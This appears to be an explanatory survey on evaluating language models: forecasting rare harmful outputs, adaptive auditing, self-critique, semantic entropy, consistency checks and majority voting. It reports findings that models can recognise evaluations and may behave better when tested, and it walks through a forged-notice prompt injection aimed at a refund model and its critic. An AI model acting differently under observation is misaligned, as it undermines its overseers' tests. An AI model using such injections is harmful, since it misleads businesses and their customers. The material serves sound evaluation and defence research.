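For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful output. They can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. They then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and fit a line to them, on a scale suggested by the statistics of extreme values. They use this line to predict how likely the worst question in a larger set is to produce the harmful output.

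On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10^-8 probability of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^-6 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should shrink to 4.5 for 10,000 questions and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of the 100,000 questions would get a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, even though the original test would almost certainly have been clean.

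Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main tests on the worst question, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false reassurance.

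The method also accounts for small risks spread over many questions. If a million questions each have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single question looks dangerous.

The experiments covered at most about a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test questions to one question from each of OpenAI's weekly users is more than a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they couldn't check it. A forecast based on only ten questions could also change noticeably with a different sample.

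Other researchers have since worked on estimating the probabilities of rare outputs directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling takes too much computation. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) requires an unsafe version of the model and uses a language model to judge the outputs, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimate.

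### Choosing test cases along the way

Testers often have time to grade only 10 to 50 cases, and they choose each one based on what they have already found. This is sensible, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume that the tester fixed the plan in advance. A tester who recalculates the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually report a weakness that doesn't exist.

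In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the system should get at least 80% of answers right in every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor starts with 1 unit of play money, picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the accuracy there is only 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the true accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average.

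If the system meets its standard everywhere, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This holds whatever groups the auditor picks and whenever they stop. Six wrong answers and four right ones bring the money to 20.25 units, so ten cases can be enough to reject the claim that the system meets its standard.

The researchers simulated a system with a hidden weakness in chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 cases to expose it. They also audited software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its results matched human readers' 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor wasn't given the categories but still learned to concentrate its tests on the weak ones.

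Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues set up a second series of bets, this one against the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find a weakness. They prove that no valid test can reliably refute this claim before the auditor has used up an agreed number of cases. Even then, passing does not show that the system is sound unless the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that exists. In the simulations, audits that followed a fixed sampling plan frequently passed flawed systems.

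The guarantee also covers only weaknesses that affect a large group of inputs, which in the experiments meant at least 5% of the total. It would not cover a one-in-a-million phrase that makes a refund model pay anybody, because the phrase is far too rare.

### When tests don't resemble use

All these methods assume some link between the test cases and the cases that matter, and in practice this assumption is the most likely to fail first. Bensalem and colleagues define a system's failure rate as the total probability, in actual use, of the inputs it gets wrong. The rate can therefore change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the system stays the same.

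Suppose the shop's model gets 20% of questions about gift vouchers wrong and everything else right. In summer, when the shop runs its test, one question in a thousand is about vouchers, so the overall error rate is 0.02%. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of being clean. After Christmas, 30% of questions are about vouchers, and the error rate rises to 6%. That is 20 times the upper bound that the rule of three correctly gave for summer customers.

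Public benchmarks may differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. To test under conditions closer to ordinary use, developers can sample past conversations or run a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They can also keep measuring failures after launch.

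Sampling past conversations doesn't account for attackers, who deliberately choose unusual inputs. If a filter leaks nothing in 15,000 attacks, the upper bound on its leak rate is 0.02%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't apply to attacks that use a new method.

The model may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. The evidence on whether this changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same even when they said they were being tested, but also an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a model behaves better whenever it detects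 a test, the trials are no longer independent, and a thousand clean answers may be little stronger evidence than one.

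## Can a model find the mistakes in its own answers?

A system that has passed every earlier test can still write a wrong reply. The easiest way to check a reply is to ask the model that wrote it. In self-critique, the model answers, is prompted to look for faults in its answer, and is then prompted to write a new version without them. A shop's refund model might draft a reply giving a customer 60 days to return a coat, compare the draft with the shop's policy, find that the limit is 30 days, and correct the reply before the customer sees it.

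Self-critique relies on mistakes being easier to recognise than to avoid. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as a sudoku, which takes much longer to fill in than to check. But the model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and it may be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it may detect that a total is wrong but identify the wrong line as the cause, or find the right line and make a new mistake when correcting it.

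### What one round gains and loses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, flags half of the 20 wrong answers and 10% of the 80 right ones, which is 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones. The model revises all 18. It corrects 5 of the wrong answers but also makes 4 of the right ones wrong, so the number of right answers rises from 80 to 81.

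The critic was fairly accurate, judging 82 of the 100 answers correctly. The gain is small because right answers outnumbered wrong ones four to one, so there were more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one.

The outcome therefore depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a share a of the first answers is right, the round fixes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the wrong answers and spoils 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the right ones. The share of right answers changes by

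0.25 × (1 − a) − 0.05 × a

This is zero when a is about 83%. A model that starts at 50% gains 10 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses 3.5. If the rates stayed the same, further rounds would bring every model closer to 83%. An accurate model has many right answers to lose, so its critic must make very few false rejections.

### Early gains and the answer key

Madaan and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2023 with Self-Refine, in which one model drafts, criticises and revises its own work several times. They reported gains on tasks that included mathematics, programming and dialogue. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that without outside feedback, revision often left answers to reasoning questions no better or made them worse. They also found that some reported gains had come from experiments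 that used the right answer to decide what to revise.

In the example, a critic with the answer key flags all 20 wrong answers and none of the right ones. With the same skill at revising, the model now fixes 10 and spoils none. It ends with 90 right answers instead of 81, though anyone who already has the answer key doesn't need the model.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that some experiments, including Self-Refine, had used weak prompts for the first answer. If the first prompt leaves out instructions that the critique prompt contains, the second answer may be better only because the critique prompt supplied them.

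Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no study had reliably shown a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Correction did work when the model had dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained for it on large amounts of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check one at a time.

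Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) counts how many answers five models corrected, and how many they changed from right to wrong, when they reviewed their own work without help. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions. In the logic puzzles, the model must make a long formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The reasoning and exam questions are multiple choice.

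| Task | Model | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning questions | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 42.8% |
| Reasoning questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
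| Expert exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

A model can check a solution to a logic puzzle against the formula piece by piece, and the models hardly ever changed a right solution to a wrong one. On the expert exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, and neither model in the table made a statistically significant gain. A model that corrects about as many answers as it spoils may just be answering again. If it had the same chance a of being right each time, independently of its first answer, it would correct a share a × (1 − a) of all answers and spoil the same share, even if it never recognised a mistake.

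Self-critique still improved the five models' pooled results on every benchmark. But Stav and colleagues compared it with a single answer, not with other ways of using the same amount of computation. Kamoi and colleagues had criticized many earlier studies for the same omission.

### Three separate skills

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separately measured how well three older models noticed, located and repaired their mistakes on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 noticed 82% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku noticed 10% and repaired 29%. A model can repair more mistakes than it notices because, when asked to check and correct a solution, it works through the problem again and sometimes gets it right.

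Li ran these tests only on wrong solutions, which makes the detection figures hard to interpret. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The tests also couldn't show how many right solutions the models would have changed to wrong ones.

Li also asked each model to name the step where it had gone wrong, then gave it that answer as a hint for repairing the error. The hint lowered the repair rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, perhaps because the models often named the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 of its 30 errors, too few to show whether the hint helped or hurt.

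Models may locate their mistakes better if they write their reasoning as separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model reasons this way, identifies the first faulty step and starts again from the last good one. This worked better than reviewing continuous reasoning, particularly with larger models.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models fix mistakes, separately from finding them. The study gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, the program listed every broken rule, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

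Size doesn't fully explain these differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, succeeded in 56%. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised drafts that Qwen3 14B had written, Llama succeeded 85% of the time and Qwen 16%.

In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation when a model got stuck. For Llama 3.1 8B on the word-count task, this often broke the repetition, but only 22% of the stuck runs then succeeded, compared with 11% when the drafts stayed.

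The best current models can therefore nearly always repair a short text given an exact list of its faults. Getting a correct list is harder for them. The experiment doesn't cover vaguer faults, such as a weak argument, which no program can list.

### Why a model's own mistakes are hard for it to see

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models judged their own answers and those from related models and other model families. For each pairing, the researchers calculated the "verifier gain", which is the share of right answers among those the critic accepts minus the share among all answers. In the 100-question example, the critic accepts 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones. About 88% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% of all answers, so the gain is 8 points. The system benefits only if it withholds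 the rejected answers or tries again, and retrying has its own problems.

The models gained least from judging their own answers and more from critics in other model families. More accurate models gained no more from judging themselves than less accurate ones did, and they tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be right. The first is that critics favour solutions like their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. The second is that newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer mistakes for a further check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases don't prove that a real check took place,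 however.

Verification helped most in mathematics and logic and least with factual knowledge. Checking a sudoku takes less skill than solving it, but checking a claim about a protein takes the same knowledge as making it. In their survey of language feedback for models, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

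Better models also make mistakes that are harder for any critic to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge their own and each other's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To compare fairly how well critics caught mistakes, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

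Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases to see why. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made the mistake easy to spot. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looked sound. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the difference. A strong model that disagrees with the key is more likely to be right than a weak one, and a critic that accepts its correct answer is scored as having made a false acceptance.

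If the critic in the example caught only 17% of the wrong answers instead of half, the round would fix 1.7 answers on average and still make 4 correct answers wrong. A more capable critic may not help much. On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a critic than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared planted mistakes with natural ones. They inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models. On school mathematics problems, the three models in the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In another 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer but the final answer was right. The researchers infer that the models can detect errors without mentioning them in writing.

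The models recovered from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones. On the original problems, the smallest R1 model ended its reasoning with a wrong result 17.5% of the time and corrected about one in nine of these in the final answer. This is probably because the planted sum conflicts with arithmetic the model can do, while its own mistakes come from the same gaps in ability that limit its checking.

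### Checking each answer many times

Self-verification can still work well with enough computation. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each promising one 50 times. In every check, the model rewrote the solution as a mathematical proof, with separate lemmas, and then searched it for errors. The system returned the solution with the best average score. If the leading solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

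The table shows how many problems the system solved. A majority vote returns the most common of the 200 answers.

| Benchmark | Problems | One attempt | Majority vote | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one competition problem, 124 of 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer. The correct solution scored 98% on the checks, while none of the 124 scored above 36%. Comparing solutions helped because the point where two of them diverge shows the model where to look for a mistake.

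These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, but the methods were very different. Lu and colleagues had each critic judge an answer once. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an older model that wasn't trained to reason at length, so it probably had more to gain from a separate check.

The method is expensive and still misses mistakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure would cost about $650 per competition problem, or $12 with some shortcuts and a cheaper model as the checker. For 495 of the MATH problems (99%), at least one of the 200 solutions was correct, but the system chose a correct one for only 467. The results also come from single runs, and the competition set has only 15 problems.

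Without such elaborate instructions, models of that period were poor at spotting wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues had other models judge hard cases from their experiments. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, recognised 69%.

### Training a critic

Developers can also train a model specifically to find mistakes. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), which looks for bugs in code. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek went further by training a model to judge its own mathematical proofs.

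They began by training a separate critic. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for giving the same grades. But the critic could give a flawed proof the right low grade while reporting faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second critic to judge whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgment in the first critic's reward.

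When the model that wrote the proofs had to assess its own proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward so that 76% depended on the grade of the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. With a worthless proof, the model receives nothing if it calls the proof correct, but up to 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong. It receives the full reward of 1 only for a correct proof that it also rates as correct, so it does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits.

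For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It refined the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

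The model also judged its own work well. On the problems it solved completely, its proofs had passed all 64 reviews, and on the others it could usually identify the real faults. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to find its own mistakes, at least in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what a correct proof is. It's less clear how often a wrong proof would pass, because the model completely solved only 20 problems in the three competitions DeepSeek used. Even if every proof that passed all 64 reviews was right, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

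Shao and colleagues also report that proofs improved when the model revised them repeatedly, up to eight attempts in all. This is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own critic graded the proofs and the model had been trained to get high grades from that critic.

### Inputs that mislead both answer and critique

These studies mostly concern unintentional mistakes. An attacker can look for an input that misleads both the answering model and the critic, because the critic usually reads the same text. Suppose a customer pastes into the chat a forged notice that head office extended the return period to 90 days yesterday. The refund model approves a late return and cites the notice. The critic checks the draft against the conversation, finds the notice there and passes the reply. The attacker can even add a sentence aimed at the critic, such as a claim that the legal department has already approved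 all such refunds.

If forged notices fooled the model and the critic 10% of the time each, and the errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But when the same sentence causes both errors, the rate may be close to 10%. The attacker can also reword the notice until a version works.

A model's recovery from planted wrong sums offers little reassurance against an attacker. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues in which deliberate interference with a model's intermediate steps led to later errors. An attacker would also choose a plausible false premise from which the model can reason consistently, rather than an error as obvious as 3 + 4 = 6. Critics in Zhou and colleagues' experiments often missed this kind of mistake.

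The shop can make the attack harder by showing the critic only the draft reply and the written policy. The critic would then see the draft's promise of 90 days alongside the policy's limit of 30. But it could no longer tell whether the reply answers the customer's question, and if the draft quoted the forged notice, the critic would still read it.

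## Does agreement among a model's answers show that they are right?

A shop can also check a model's answer by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers, called samples, can differ. If ten samples give five different return periods for a coat, the model is probably guessing. If all ten give 30 days, the shop may be inclined to trust them.

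Disagreement among a model's answers is good evidence of a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Agreement is weaker evidence when a larger share of the model's mistakes are repeatable, and that share seems to have grown.

### Comparing an answer with fresh samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used disagreement among a model's answers to find false statements without consulting any reference work. They had GPT-3, then a leading model, write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and 20 more samples from the same prompt for each passage. In the best version of the method, a second model, ChatGPT, judged whether each sample supported each sentence of the original passage. The sentence's score is the average of these judgments, with yes counted as 0 and no as 1. If a passage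 gives somebody's birthplace as Leeds and 18 of the 20 samples don't support this, the sentence scores 0.9 and the birthplace is probably invented.

Human readers had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly false, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 93% of the time, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. It was harder to find the seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely, and SelfCheckGPT scored 53% on this task, compared with 30% for random flagging. The score rose to 65% when ChatGPT compared the sentences with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the samples.

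### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Counting different answers is harder than it sounds, because "30 days", "You have thirty days" and "Within 30 days of purchase" are one answer in three wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model decides this.
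3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

In the simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose seven of ten answers give the return period as 30 days, two give 14 days and one gives 60. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The shop picks a threshold, and the model abstains or passes the customer to a person whenever the entropy exceeds it.

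Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models from 2023. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping, identified the wrong answer 69% of the time, and asking the model how likely its answer was to be true did so 70% of the time.

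The grouping step also introduces errors. One model gave two different answers when repeatedly asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked repeatedly which protein a particular cancer drug acts on sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They say the method isn't suited to errors a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from its training data.

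### Errors that repeat

Agreement among a model's answers measures how consistently it answers, not whether it is right. A model that had learned an outdated refund policy would give the old return period ten times out of ten, and the entropy of its answers would be zero. Ten identical answers are also limited evidence of consistency. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that gives some other answer up to 26% of the time.

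Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on newer models and found that all samples fell into a single group on 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one between 48% and 62% of the time across seven datasets, so on some of them it was no better than guessing.

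The two studies differ in ways that explain part of the drop. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of text similarity, which may put two sums of money in the same group when they differ by one digit. A variant that used the similarity measure directly, without forming groups, scored 77% on reading handwritten cheques and 75% on financial summaries, where the standard method scored 50% and 49%. The samples must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping hid. On the other five datasets, though, this variant reached at most 67%. The questions also differed. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source texts because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Pawar and colleagues supplied a text for some of their datasets, and a model that misreads a text may well misread it the same way each time.

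Pawar and colleagues also tried measuring certainty by the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, which can be low even when all its samples agree. This often worked better than semantic entropy on GPT-5.4. But when every sample gave the same wrong answer, that answer scored as more certain than a typical right answer in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset.

In long answers, semantic entropy can also be worse at flagging a false claim that follows another. In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined runs of false claims in long answers from small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in the run, and there were nearly four times as many of the later ones. For example, once a biography contains an invented employer, an invented job title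 there is a natural continuation, so the model's sampled answers vary less on it. Anyone who uses semantic entropy to check long answers should therefore pay most attention to the first doubtful sentence.

Rewording a question exposes some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes mistakes that disappear when the question is put in equivalent words from those that recur in every wording. It uses "confabulation" for the recurring mistakes, which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.

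### Answers that must fit together

A tester can also ask different questions whose answers constrain each other. If the refund model's answers allow a customer to return a coat after 20 days but not after 10, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the policy.

This makes logical consistency checks attractive where nobody has an answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where a model may be better than any available judge, or where the truth isn't known yet. They found contradictions in all three areas they tried. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, which a record can't do. A model making bail decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a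 crime to the defendant's record.

For forecasts, the size of a contradiction can be expressed in money. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a trader could sell a $0.60 ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least $0.20 whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues used this guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing forecasters years before the outcomes are known, but this tendency across forecasters doesn't show that any single forecast is right.

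When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model that handles refunds uses a 60-day limit when the correct limit is 30. It will allow returns after 20, 45 and 59 days and refuse one after 61. These answers are consistent, but the ones for 45 and 59 days are wrong. A forecaster that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance is also consistent on such pairs, but its forecasts are useless.

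### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

Agreement can be used to choose an answer as well as to flag doubtful ones. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, picks the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes.

The usual justification is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If the probability is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of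 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Samples from one model satisfy the independence condition rather well, since each is a fresh random draw. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, an unreviewed preprint with short proofs, found almost no correlation between repeated runs of a small model beyond what the difficulty of each problem explains. But difficulty varies, so a model that is right more than half the time on average may still be wrong most of the time on many questions.

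Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60 of 100 questions and 15% of the time on the other 40. On each of those 40, it usually gives the same wrong answer. A single sample is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over many samples gets the 60 easier questions right and the 40 harder ones wrong, so it also scores 60%. Someone who carelessly applied Condorcet's theorem to the average would have predicted nearly 100%.

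The right answer wins the vote if it is more common than any other answer. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

### When the most common answer is wrong

A model might give one particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.4 and the right answer with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is spread over wrong answers that hardly ever repeat. For this question, the table shows the chance that at least one of n samples is right (pass@n) and the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

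| Samples | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

Ten samples do slightly better than one because the scattered answers rarely win the vote. Beyond ten, more samples only make it clearer that the wrong answer is more common than the right one. Bay and Yearick use the law of large numbers to prove the general result. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the model's most probable answer eventually wins. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the most probable answer is right, and more samples cannot raise that share.

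In this example the shop would at least have a warning, since the winning answer gets only about 40% of the votes and the entropy is high. It would have no warning if the wrong answer had a probability of 0.95.

Researchers have measured the gap in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the GSM8K samples, along with another group's published set of 256 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The figures below are shares of problems.

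| Benchmark | Model | Samples per problem | One sample | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting clearly beats a single sample in every row. On MATH-500 this was largely because the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was the most common on 45% of the problems even though it had more than half the votes on only 20%. Overall accuracy in this log levelled off after about 64 samples and changed little from there to 256. The title *When More Sampling Hurts* is therefore true of individual problems but not of the overall accuracy here.

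On 43% of the MATH-500 problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one. Brown and colleagues found a similar gap on MATH with Llama 3 8B. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of picking an answer, two of which used a reward model (a model trained to score answers). The largest gain in the share of problems where the picked answer was right was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

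Brown and colleagues checked whether the correct answers among 10,000 samples were right only by luck. They read the reasoning behind 105 GSM8K answers that counted as correct, and over 90% of it was sound. On the problems that the model rarely solved, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions. Three of the other four counted as correct only because they matched a wrong answer in the answer key, all on the same problem. A checker that could recognise sound reasoning would therefore have had sound solutions to find. The repeated self-checks of Zhao and colleagues are one method that can beat the vote.

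These models are small and old, and current ones would do far better on both benchmarks. A better model raises the limit because its most common answer is right more often. The limit still exists for any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong.

### Varying the prompt

If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, different instructions might lead it to another answer. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this in AIMO 3, the third round of a mathematics competition for AI systems, with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight times on each problem and chose an answer by a vote that gave more weight to more confident attempts. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

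Nitarach then gave the model other instructions for some of the attempts, such as to try small cases first, to work backwards from the conditions, or to classify the problem before solving it. With three different mixtures of instructions, the model solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. A prompt that told it to write code first looked promising when it solved 41, but it solved 38 and 34 in two repeats.

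Nitarach concludes that variety makes results worse, but the data can't show this, because each mixture ran only once and the 21 runs with the ordinary prompt ranged from 34 to 42. The results do rule out a large improvement, although there was room for one. The competition's hosts report that the same model found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 problems, and at least once in 100 attempts on about 49. The average vote, which used eight attempts, solved about six fewer problems than the figure for 20 attempts, although some of this gap comes from the difference in the number of attempts.

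More votes didn't help when time was limited. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 31 problems on average with eight attempts per problem. With 32 attempts it solved 26, because each attempt had less time and was less likely to succeed.

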